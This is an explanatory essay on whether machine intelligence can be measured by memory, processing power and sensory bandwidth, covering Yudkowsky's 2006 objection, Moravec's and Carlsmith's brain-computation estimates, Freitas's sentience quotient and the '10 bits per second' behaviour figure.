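# Measuring machine intelligence by memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth

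## What was the proposal, and what was the reply?

A resource-counting metric rates a system by the hardware, energy, data or code it has or uses, regardless of what the system achieves. The simplest such metric for machine intelligence consists of three numbers: the size of a machine's memory, the speed of its processor and the amount of information its sensors take in each second. An engineer can read all three off a specification sheet without testing the machine, which is convenient because researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is or how to test for it. However, a computer can have a great deal of hardware and do nothing useful with it.

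At a workshop in 2006, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher suggested measuring machine intelligence by memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its risks, immediately objected that this counted the resources a system uses as an achievement. He later proposed in writing to measure the results a system obtains relative to the resources it uses to obtain them.

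### The exchange at AGI '06

The workshop on artificial general intelligence, AGI '06, took place in Washington, DC, on 20 and 21 May 2006. An artificial general intelligence is a system that can cope with many kinds of problem, unlike a chess program or a spam filter. The workshop was the first held by the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, and its speakers came from universities, IBM and small companies, KurzweilAI reported in *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006). Pei Wang, who spoke there, puts the attendance at around 40. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang (2007) recalls that the participants had no common definition of what they hoped to build, though they agreed that intelligence was worth studying as a whole. *AGI 2006*, the record of the proceedings in the bibliography dblp, lists a chapter on responsible AGI that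 Yudkowsky wrote with five others.

By Yudkowsky's account, a conversation had turned to defining "intelligence" when a researcher suggested measuring an agent's intelligence by its processing cycles per second, bits of memory and bits of sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky replied with a remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that lines of code should be counted as lines spent, not lines produced. He then asked whether, if two agents accomplish the same task, the one that needed more memory, processing and sensory input is not surely the less intelligent.

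That version comes from a blog essay about effort, in which Yudkowsky complains that people watch others who succeed strain and end up admiring the strain. He told the story again, with slightly different details, in *Optimization* (13 September 2008). The "medium-prominent" researcher became "a senior mainstream AI type", the workshop was not mentioned, and the three quantities became RAM, processing power and sensory input bandwidth. More importantly, a formula replaced the question about "the same task".

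Neither account gives the researcher's name, and the proposal is known only from its critic's description. The researcher may have meant a definition of intelligence, a rough predictor of it, or a ceiling on how much of it a machine could have, and these are very different claims. It may also have been a passing thought. To test the idea fairly, we have to look for its best defence in other authors, who argued at length and in print that we can learn something about minds from hardware.

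The proposal was unusual for an AI researcher, judging by a survey in the workshop's proceedings. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions, 18 of them from AI researchers. None of the 18 equates intelligence with hardware. Four mention limited resources, but as a constraint under which an intelligent system has to perform. One of these, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

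The proposal is closer to some of the psychologists' definitions in the collection. F. N. Freeman's definition begins with "sensory capacity" and includes quickness and span of attention. Hans Eysenck used "intelligence" in three senses: Intelligence A for the biological substrate of mental ability, Intelligence B for how that substrate shows in real life, and Intelligence C for performance on tests. Memory, speed and bandwidth are close to a machine's Intelligence A. In that sense the researcher's usage was respectable, as long as nobody confused the machine's equipment with what the equipment accomplishes.

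### What the three numbers measure

All three are based on the bit, the smallest unit of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each further bit doubles the number of possibilities a message can distinguish, so ten bits can identify one possibility among 1,024, and 20 bits one among roughly a million. The mathematician Claude Shannon introduced the word to the literature in 1948 and credited it to John W. Tukey, who had shortened "binary digit" to "bit" in a 1947 Bell Labs memo, according to *Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication"* from History of Information. Eight bits make a byte, a million bytes a megabyte and a billion bytes a gigabyte.

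RAM, short for random-access memory, is a computer's working memory. It holds the programs that are running and the data they are using, and the processor can read or change any item in about the same time, wherever in memory it is. Most RAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so computers keep data on disks and similar storage, which is slower, cheaper and much larger. The amount of RAM therefore measures how much a machine can have ready for use at one moment, and is a poor guide to how much it has stored.

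Processing power is the amount of calculation a machine can do per second, and engineers measure it in several units. The cycles in Yudkowsky's first account are ticks of the processor's internal clock. An older unit, MIPS, counts millions of instructions per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of those per second. These units can't be converted at a fixed rate, because one processor may complete several instructions per tick while another needs several ticks for one instruction.

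Sensory bandwidth is the amount of information, in bits per second, that a system takes in through its senses or inputs. Engineers use "bandwidth" for the maximum rate at which a communications channel can carry information, a quantity that MIT's *Information Theory* traces to the same Shannon paper. A camera that records a million points of light 30 times a second, with eight bits for each point, delivers 240 million raw bits per second. A chess program that reads its opponent's moves from a keyboard at five characters a second takes in 40 bits per second. By this measure alone, the camera scores six million times as high as the chess program.

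The three figures are also awkward to combine. Memory is an amount, measured in bytes, while processing power and bandwidth are rates, measured in operations per second and bits per second. If one machine has twice the memory of another and half the speed, the researcher can't use the metric to rank them without deciding how many bytes should count as much as one operation per second. Yudkowsky's accounts don't include such a conversion. Without it, the researcher could rank one machine above another only if it was ahead on at least one figure and behind on none.

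### Three meanings of "resources"

Both sides of the exchange discussed memory, processing power and bandwidth without saying which of three quantities they meant. *Resources available* are what a system has, *resources used* are what it uses on a given task, and *minimum sufficient resources* are the least that any system would need to do that task.

An invented example shows how they differ. Two programs solve the same sliding-tile puzzle and return the same solution. The compact program has a good rule for discarding hopeless positions, so it uses only one megabyte of memory and one million operations. The bulky program examines and stores every position it reaches, which takes one gigabyte and one billion operations, a thousand times as much of each. The compact program runs on a large workstation and the bulky one on a laptop.

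| | Compact program | Bulky program | Which figure is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources available | 64 gigabytes; 80 billion operations per second | 8 gigabytes; 10 billion operations per second | Compact, 8 times |
| Resources used on the puzzle | 1 megabyte; 1 million operations | 1 gigabyte; 1 billion operations | Bulky, 1,000 times |
| Minimum sufficient resources for the puzzle | At most 1 megabyte, and at most 1 million operations | The same | Neither |

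Someone who measures intelligence by available resources will rank the compact program first, but only because it runs on the computer with more resources. Swapping the two computers would reverse the ranking, even though the programs stayed the same.

Measuring intelligence by the resources used rates the bulky program a thousand times higher than the compact one, even though their solutions are identical. Yudkowsky's question exposed this absurdity. If resource use counts against a program instead, the compact one ranks first.

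The minimum sufficient resources cannot rank the programs, because they are a property of the puzzle. They do provide a measure of waste, by which the bulky program uses at least a thousand times what the puzzle requires. The true multiple may be higher, since the compact program's figures prove only that one megabyte and one million operations are enough, and a cleverer programmer may need less. There may also be no single minimum. Programmers can often save operations by storing intermediate results, or save memory by recalculating them, so the program that uses the least memory may not be the one that uses the fewest operations.

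Given these distinctions, Yudkowsky and the researcher seem to have disagreed less directly at the workshop. In both of Yudkowsky's accounts, the researcher speaks of *the agent's* memory or *its* RAM, which most naturally means what the system has, though this wording is a critic's paraphrase and therefore weak evidence. Yudkowsky asked about what an agent *uses*. The compact program on the workstation can have the most resources while using the least. One can believe that a system with more hardware will generally be able to do more, and also that, of two systems that do the same thing, the one that uses less is better designed.

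The words "the same task" also matter. Suppose no program can solve a harder puzzle in less than 20 gigabytes of memory. The laptop now fails however good its software is, while the workstation could succeed. The results are no longer equal, so Yudkowsky's question does not arise, and the outcome depends on whether a machine has the minimum resources for the task. The researcher may have had cases like this in mind. But the extra memory only makes success possible, because the workstation would also fail without a program for the puzzle.

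### Power or efficiency

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it uses. Optimisation power is how unlikely an outcome at least as good would have been by default, measured in bits. Alternatively, one might measure how much prior cognitive optimisation (roughly, earlier design work by some intelligence) would be needed to get the same result with equal or fewer resources.

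Yudkowsky's metric uses bits to measure how improbable an achievement is, whereas the researcher's used them to measure what a machine can store and take in. The researcher's three quantities are now in the denominator. When a reader objected that a man would then become stupider on losing his limbs, Yudkowsky replied that the man loses optimisation power, the ability to shape the world. Intelligence, Yudkowsky wrote, is the efficient use of "time/CPU/RAM/sensory/motor resources" in optimising, where CPU means the computer's processor.

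The fraction must include results as well as resources. Yudkowsky's earlier essay jokes that if using less were all that mattered, an agent with no computing power would be the most intelligent of all, and he objected to any metric that made him dumber than a rock. Within weeks of *Optimization*, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he called dividing results by resources "a very naive method", though he still held that a measure of intelligence must take resources into account somehow.

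In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter reject even that, arguing that adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If computation is always limited in the real world, adding the limits is superfluous because every real system works under them anyway. But if the limits could fall away, including them would be wrong. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the formidable machines that resulted were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human. They think nobody would call it *more* intelligent than a human just because its brain is so much smaller.

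The rat example is persuasive as a description of how people talk, but Yudkowsky has an example that supports the opposite view. Natural selection made the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but he still calls evolution stupid by human standards because it used so much more time and material than engineers do. Many people will find both examples persuasive, probably because they have never had to choose between capability and efficiency when using the word "intelligence". We mostly compare people with other people, whose brains are similar in size and energy use, and the more capable people are usually also the more efficient ones. Machines can differ a millionfold in the resources they use, so a more capable machine can be much less efficient.

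Part of the disagreement, then, is about which quantity to call intelligence. Legg and Hutter say a key goal of AI research is to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted to call intelligence. But choosing a definition doesn't settle whether to minimize hardware or add more. If intelligence means power, hardware deserves attention to the extent that extra memory, speed or sensory input improves results. If intelligence means efficiency, adding hardware may leave a system no more intelligent, or even less so, while enabling it to do more.

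## Can brains and machines be ranked by processing power and memory?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published a much more careful version of the unnamed researcher's suggestion eight years before the AGI '06 workshop. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) put animals and computers on one chart, with processing power in MIPS on one axis and memory in megabytes on the other. Moravec then forecast when a cheap computer would have the processing power and memory of a human brain.

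Other writers have compared brains with machines and reached very different results. By one count, a processor that Intel introduced in 2005 was already ahead of the brain, but by Moravec's it was thousands of times behind. The writers mostly agreed about the biology but counted different things.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started from robot vision. Thirty years of work had shown that a computer could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow a patch of grey, as smart bombs do, with 10 MIPS, and follow a road with 100 MIPS. If a robot's eyesight improves this regularly with processing power, one might be able to convert an animal's eyesight into MIPS.

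He tried the conversion on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robots do comparable work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, and he knew that robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The sum is then:

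1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The human brain is about 1,500 cubic centimetres in volume, which Moravec estimated to be 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much processing per cubic centimetre as the retina, the whole brain's processing power is equivalent to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

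Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each cell.

Moravec estimated the brain's memory from its number of synapses, the connections between neurons, where most of that memory seems to be. He assumed that each synapse can be in enough distinguishable states to store one byte, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses would hold 100 terabytes.

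The two estimates give a ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, which computers had also kept to since the 1940s. Moravec explained the ratio by what customers will tolerate. A computer with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its whole memory. With much less memory it can run only small programs, and with much more it feels slow, as buyers of the later versions of the original Macintosh discovered. Moravec listed exceptions, such as video processors, which have many MIPS per megabyte, and data libraries, which have many megabytes per MIPS. Because of these exceptions, we can't always infer a system's memory from its speed, so we still have to decide how many bytes are worth one operation per second. The brain's apparent agreement with the ratio is also weak evidence, since Moravec chose one byte per synapse as a convenient round figure.

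Below are some of the 1998 ratings, along with one for a guppy that Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave later.

| | Rating in MIPS | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Housefly | 100 | 100,000 neurons at 1,000 instructions per second each |
| Guppy | About 1,000 | Comparison with the computer on a self-navigating vehicle |
| Deep Blue, playing chess | 3 million | Chess positions examined per second |
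| Deep Blue, doing anything else | 1,000 | Its general-purpose processors |
| Human brain | 100 million | The retina, scaled up by volume |
| Human, calculating like a computer | Under one millionth | Speed of general-purpose calculation |

### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec tested his figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS, against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match that speed, or one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain, which did not evolve for chess, to the game with an efficiency of one thirtieth. If so, he and Deep Blue had about the same amount of processing power to use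 on chess, which would explain why the match was close.

This is a weak test, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the retina had led Moravec to a figure ten times higher, he would have needed an efficiency of one in 300, and I doubt many readers would have found that harder to believe. The test also assumes that playing chess at Kasparov's level takes a particular amount of computation, regardless of who or what is playing. The mathematician Warren D. Smith pointed out in *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)* (2006) that by that year a commercial program on a 1,200-megahertz desktop processor had a rating of 2845, higher than that of any human then playing.

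### The smallest computer that could do the same

The workshop proposal seemed to credit a system for its hardware, however badly the system used it. Moravec instead rated thinkers by the "smallest universal computer needed to mimic their behavior", according to the caption of the chart, *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (1998). People can program a universal computer to do any computation, given enough memory and time.

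Moravec was estimating the minimum resources needed to produce an animal's behaviour, so an animal that wasted half its neurons wouldn't get a higher rating. The compact and bulky puzzle programs from the previous section would likewise receive the same rating. Yudkowsky's objection about rewarding waste therefore doesn't apply to Moravec's ratings of animals.

It does still apply to his ratings of computers. The chart places a universal computer at its own speed and memory size, on the grounds that someone *could* program it to imitate anything else rated at that level. It rates animals by what their behaviour requires. An idle supercomputer therefore ranks far above a housefly that is finding food and avoiding being swatted.

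The minimum is also hard to find. Moravec's 100 instructions per detection came from the vision programs he knew. If a programmer managed each detection in ten instructions, the human brain's rating would fall to 10 million MIPS, even though human intelligence had not changed.

Finally, something can be hard to mimic even if it isn't intelligent. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses this example to argue against inferring a neuron's abilities from the size of the program needed to predict it. The same objection applies to whole animals. For Moravec's rating to measure intelligence, we would have to say which parts of an animal's behaviour count, and then we would be measuring what the animal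 achieves after all.

### Counting transistors and synapses

Smith's comparison dates from June 2006, a month after the workshop, and it really is a raw count of parts. Intel's 3.6-gigahertz Xeon, introduced in 2005, had 286 million transistors, the tiny switches from which engineers build processors. Smith treated a pair of transistors as roughly comparable to one synapse, and supposed that every pair could do something useful at every tick of the chip's clock:

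½ × 286 million transistors × 3.6 billion ticks per second ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁷ bit operations per second.

For the brain, he multiplied 10¹² to 10¹⁵ synapses by 400 signals per second, the most he thought a typical synapse could sustain. That gave 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁷ bit operations per second, so even the highest estimate put the brain slightly below a single processor.

Smith knew that these were only crude upper bounds. He calculated that a brain whose neurons all fired 400 times a second would give off at least 2,000 watts and quickly kill the person. He estimated from the brain's oxygen consumption that neurons in the human cortex actually fire at most about 1.4 times a second on average. The Xeon would probably overheat too if all its transistors switched at every clock tick.

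Moravec's method gives a very different answer for the same chip. If the Xeon completes one instruction per tick, it runs at 3,600 MIPS, about one 28,000th of his figure for the brain. If it completes three, his figure for the brain is still more than 9,000 times higher.

The transistor count overstates the chip's processing power because a single useful operation takes many transistors working together. Carlsmith shows how large the error can be with the V100, an Nvidia AI chip. It has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second, so multiplying the two, as Smith does but without his halving, gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. We can correct the count for the V100 because engineers designed it and know what its parts do, but nobody can confidently make the same correction for the brain.

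Smith saw hardware as a reason to take artificial intelligence seriously, because the crudest estimates no longer gave a reason why computers couldn't equal people. He did not conclude that the Xeon was intelligent. He based his definition of intelligence on scores for solving problems, and wrote that there seemed no hope in the foreseeable future of computers beating people at recognising common objects or at the board game Go. Within about ten years, programs had caught up with the best humans at Go and were very good at recognising objects. But they used much more hardware than one Xeon, so their success doesn't settle whether a 2005 chip would have been enough with the right program.

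### The sentience quotient

Robert Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, proposed a scale for comparing any minds at all, including those of extraterrestrials. The article appeared in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. Its "sentience quotient", or SQ, is:

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

Here I is the rate at which a brain processes information, in bits per second, and M is its mass in kilograms. Because SQ is a logarithm, each extra point means ten times as much processing per kilogram. A human neuron weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and, by Freitas's estimate, processes 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second. Dividing the rate by the mass gives at least 10¹³, or an SQ of about +13.

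The scale runs from −70 to +50. The lowest score belongs to an imaginary brain with the mass of the universe that takes the age of the universe to process one bit. Freitas took the upper limit from quantum mechanics. A Venus flytrap, which can count two touches before it snaps shut, scores about +1. Freitas gave the Apple II home computer +5 and the Cray-1 supercomputer about +9.

The formula divides processing speed by mass, whereas Yudkowsky divides results by resources. Both put a resource in the denominator, but processing speed is also a resource, so a brain's SQ does not measure whether it has ever solved a problem.

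The quotient also ignores size. Doubling the number of neurons in a brain doubles both I and M, so the SQ stays the same. Freitas found that all animals with neurons score within several points of humans, and noted that rotifers (microscopic water animals), honeybees and people have "brainpower with roughly equivalent efficiencies". That may be an interesting fact about neurons, but a measure of intelligence should at least clearly separate a person from a bee. A graphics card that weighs two kilograms and does 10¹⁴ operations per second would score +13.7, slightly above a human, even if each operation handled only a single bit.

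Freitas presented the SQ as a limit on potential, and warned that a badly programmed brain with a high SQ "could still be very stupid". The researcher at the workshop may have meant this too. But the SQ is an odd choice of limit, because we would expect a bigger brain of the same quality to have a higher limit.

### Later estimates of the brain's computation

Carlsmith's 2020 report is much more thorough than any of these. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published it to help predict when AI systems might match people. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, of which he trusted most the one that starts from the brain's mechanisms:

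- The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.
- Reproducing the effect of one signal takes at least one FLOP. Allowing up to 100 covers more complicated effects and some models of how synapses learn.
- The total is therefore between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A computer must also calculate when each neuron fires, but Carlsmith found that the processing power needed for several standard models of neuron firing falls within the same range. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary. Moravec's figure is near the low end of the range if we treat an instruction as roughly equal to a FLOP.

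Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's method. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Researchers have trained neural networks (programs made of many simple, connected units) to predict the signals that the retina sends, and Carlsmith estimated that running such networks for a whole retina would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, although a smaller network might be enough.

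Scaling up from the retina to the brain is just as uncertain. The brain has between 4,000 and 100,000 times the volume of the retina, depending on the measurements used. It has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Combining all these options, Carlsmith found that the retina method gave anything from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations per second for the brain. Moravec's own estimates changed for the same reason. He recalled in 2004 that he had reached 10¹² in the early 1970s by counting switching operations, then 10¹³ in the 1980s by scaling up the retina by its number of neurons, and then 10¹⁴ by scaling it up by volume.

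Some estimates are far higher because they are for *emulating* a brain, that is, copying its internal workings at various levels of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's emulation estimates of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOPS. Eric Drexler compared AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks and arrived at less than 10¹⁵. We should expect emulation to take more computing power than doing the same tasks, since a pocket calculator can do a schoolchild's multiplication without copying the child's neurons.

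Newer work has not narrowed the range. Two papers published within about a month of each other both assume that the brain has 86 billion neurons, but their estimates differ widely. *More than MACs* (2025) assumes an average firing rate of 0.7 times a second and a power use of 20 watts. It estimates 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt, or about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ per second in total. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) instead assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, and counts 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing. This gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a second method gives 6.2 × 10¹⁸.

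The closest figures from the two papers still differ by more than a hundredfold. Using maximum rather than average firing rates raises the estimate by more than a thousandfold, though other assumptions partly offset this. The average seems better for estimating what the brain really does because, as Smith noted, a brain cannot run at its maximum everywhere without overheating.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of processing power and 10¹⁵ bytes of memory for the human brain. The memory figure is ten times Moravec's. The paper adopts the brain as a convenient unit and does not claim that a computer of that size would think like a person. It notes that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer", because the total depends on which events in the brain one counts as operations.

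Attempts to simulate brains show that having as much hardware as a brain does not guarantee having its abilities. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations on large clusters of chips that approach the human brain in scale but use very simplified neurons. None of these is a working human mind. The researchers lack the data to set the connections correctly and do not know which biological details matter. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, few enough for any laptop to handle, but a researcher who was trying to simulate it told Carlsmith that no model yet captured even half of its biological behaviour. Later models reproduce some specific behaviours.

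Comparing memory is no easier. According to *Hostages* (2026), the largest artificial neural networks have 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. People often compare parameters to synapses, and by that measure these networks have 100 to 10,000 times less memory than a person. Yet they can recall facts from far more subjects than any one person knows. They have trained on some 10¹³ words or word fragments, while a person encounters perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood.

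### Elephants, crows and people

Comparisons between species also suggest that the total number of neurons does not determine intelligence, since elephants have more neurons than we do but are not cleverer. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, in *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014), counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. Almost 98% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer that is most important for reasoning and planning, is twice as heavy as ours but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a human.

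Counting only the cortex puts humans back ahead of elephants. We may be choosing this measure because it gives the answer we wanted, but it has some independent support. The human cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet Carlsmith cites reports of people born without one whose intelligence was only mildly affected. Others born without one have had severe difficulties. He still did not reduce his estimate by 80%, partly because the cerebellum makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and probably matters a great deal for tasks such as surgery.

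Crows and their relatives solve problems that defeat many animals with much larger brains, which counts against ranking brains by size. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, in *Birds Have Primate-Like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (2016), found that a raven, the largest member of the crow family, has about 1.2 billion neurons in the part of its forebrain that corresponds to our cortex. A capuchin monkey has about as many in its cortex, though its brain weighs more than three times as much. The finding favours comparing brains by neuron count rather than volume, and so weakens the case for Moravec's use of volume to scale his estimate from the retina to the whole brain.

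People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. A correlation is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, who pooled 88 studies in 2015, found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence. Gideon Nave and colleagues, in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), measured 0.19 in more than 13,000 British adults. Squaring these figures shows that about 4 to 6% of the variation in scores goes with variation in brain volume.

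These findings suggest that the amount of hardware matters, but its type and arrangement matter at least as much. The findings also come from animals whose brains all use neurons, so there is even less reason to expect a brain and a computer with equal amounts of hardware to do equal work.

### Did affordable hardware arrive on time?

Moravec predicted that 100 million MIPS would reach home computers before 2030. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, for instance when their "brains" cost about $1,000. His forecast was about hardware, but he expected software to follow. John McCarthy, his former adviser and one of the founders of AI, had argued that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied, in effect, that AI programs had achieved so little because they had stayed at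 about 1 MIPS, the power of an insect's brain, from 1960 to 1990.

The forecast for processing speed was very accurate. In 2020 Carlsmith cited the V100, which did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that performs about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at a list price of $1,999, which is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

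I think Moravec's prediction about speed was correct, although a graphics card reaches this speed only by doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. A general-purpose desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per tick at 5 billion ticks per second, would manage 320,000 MIPS, about one 300th of what he specified. But his estimate came from image processing, which graphics cards are good at, and modern AI programs consist largely of the same sort of arithmetic.

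Moravec estimated that a machine would need 100 terabytes of memory to match the brain, about 3,000 times the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes. His rule of one megabyte per MIPS no longer holds for this kind of hardware. This matters because Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the speed of the connections between chips have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain. Disks can hold 100 terabytes, but they are far too slow to serve as working memory.

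Whether the card matches a brain in speed depends on which estimate is right. It is ten times faster than necessary at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and a thousand times too slow at the top.

Moravec also wrote that computers "suitable for humanlike robots" would appear in the 2020s. The robots have been slower to arrive. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Derek Shiller (2026) thinks that affordable household robots could soon be common, but that technical difficulties and cost may just as well keep most people from owning one.

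## What does sensory bandwidth say about intelligence?

The researcher at AGI '06 wanted to count sensory bandwidth as well as memory and processing power. This has some appeal, because a system can't respond to something it hasn't perceived, and one that perceives more has more to learn from. But people seem to use only a tiny part of what their senses take in. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that our senses gather about 10⁹ bits per second, while our behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

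### Ten bits per second

The figure of 10⁹ comes from the eye. A cone, one of the cells that detect light in the daytime, can transmit about 270 bits per second. Each eye has about 6 million cones, which makes 1.6 billion bits per second.

Measuring behaviour in bits is harder, because the number of bits depends on how finely one distinguishes between actions. Recording a typist's finger movements to the nearest micron would give far more distinct actions than recording them to the nearest centimetre. Zheng and Meister give the person a task and count only the differences that affect the outcome. For a typist, this means counting which keys are pressed and ignoring millisecond differences in timing, which don't change the text.

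An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters per word, that is ten keystrokes a second. A choice among 32 equally likely keys would carry five bits, but English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is then:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

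Typists rely on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister put the result another way, saying that a typist could produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

The typist's speed might be limited by slow fingers, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perceiving from moving, such as solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The competitor studies the scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of study. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so Cherry took in 65 bits while studying it, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second.

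Other tasks in the survey range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. Ten bits per second is therefore only a rough figure, but even 50 is one twenty-millionth of 10⁹.

Critics object that the survey leaves out much of what the nervous system does. In a *New York Times* report by Zimmer (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei pointed to the unconscious signals that keep us standing and walking. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, estimates that coordinating the joints takes 465 bits per second. Adding this would raise the total almost fiftyfold, but the senses would still take in about two million times as much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) interprets the 10 bits more narrowly, as the information that changes the outcome of a task, and this seems the most defensible reading.

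In reply to another objection, Zheng and Meister argue that the feeling most of us have of taking in a whole scene in sharp detail is an illusion, because our eyes resolve fine detail only near the centre of gaze. They say we don't notice this because we can look wherever we like. They also doubt that anyone has a photographic memory, since such a person would win every memory contest, and the champions still take in roughly 10 bits per second.

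Zheng and Meister have more trouble answering the objection that sights may shape the brain without our noticing. They cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their brains partly rewired to match. Zheng and Meister calculate that even if the kittens learned the new range perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this counts only one fact about the kittens' surroundings, and an animal also learns what many particular objects and places look like. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes the 10-bit figure as contested.

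Even if the figure is right, the rest of our sensory bandwidth is still useful. A driver may need only a few bits in any one second, but those bits could come from the road, the mirror or the speedometer. The driver can't know in advance which, so the eyes have to take in far more than the driver will use.

More bandwidth helps less when something else is the limit. Elon Musk has said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aims to give people a faster connection to computers because communicating through one's fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate at about 10 bits per second, which a telephone can handle. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* acknowledges that extra electrodes can reduce errors and delays, but suggests that the rate at which people form new intentions may rise much more slowly.

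### A child's eyes and a model's reading

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses sensory bandwidth to argue that AI programs can't learn how the world works from text alone. His targets are language models, programs that learn by predicting the next piece of a text. In 2024 LeCun argued that a four-year-old has taken in far more data by eye than the largest of them have read. His assumptions are in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* and, more fully, in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*:

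- A language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words) of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them.
- A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
- The optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, breaks this down into a million fibres per eye, each carrying ten bytes per second.

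Multiplying 57.6 million seconds by 20 million bytes gives 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, more than 50 times what the model has read.

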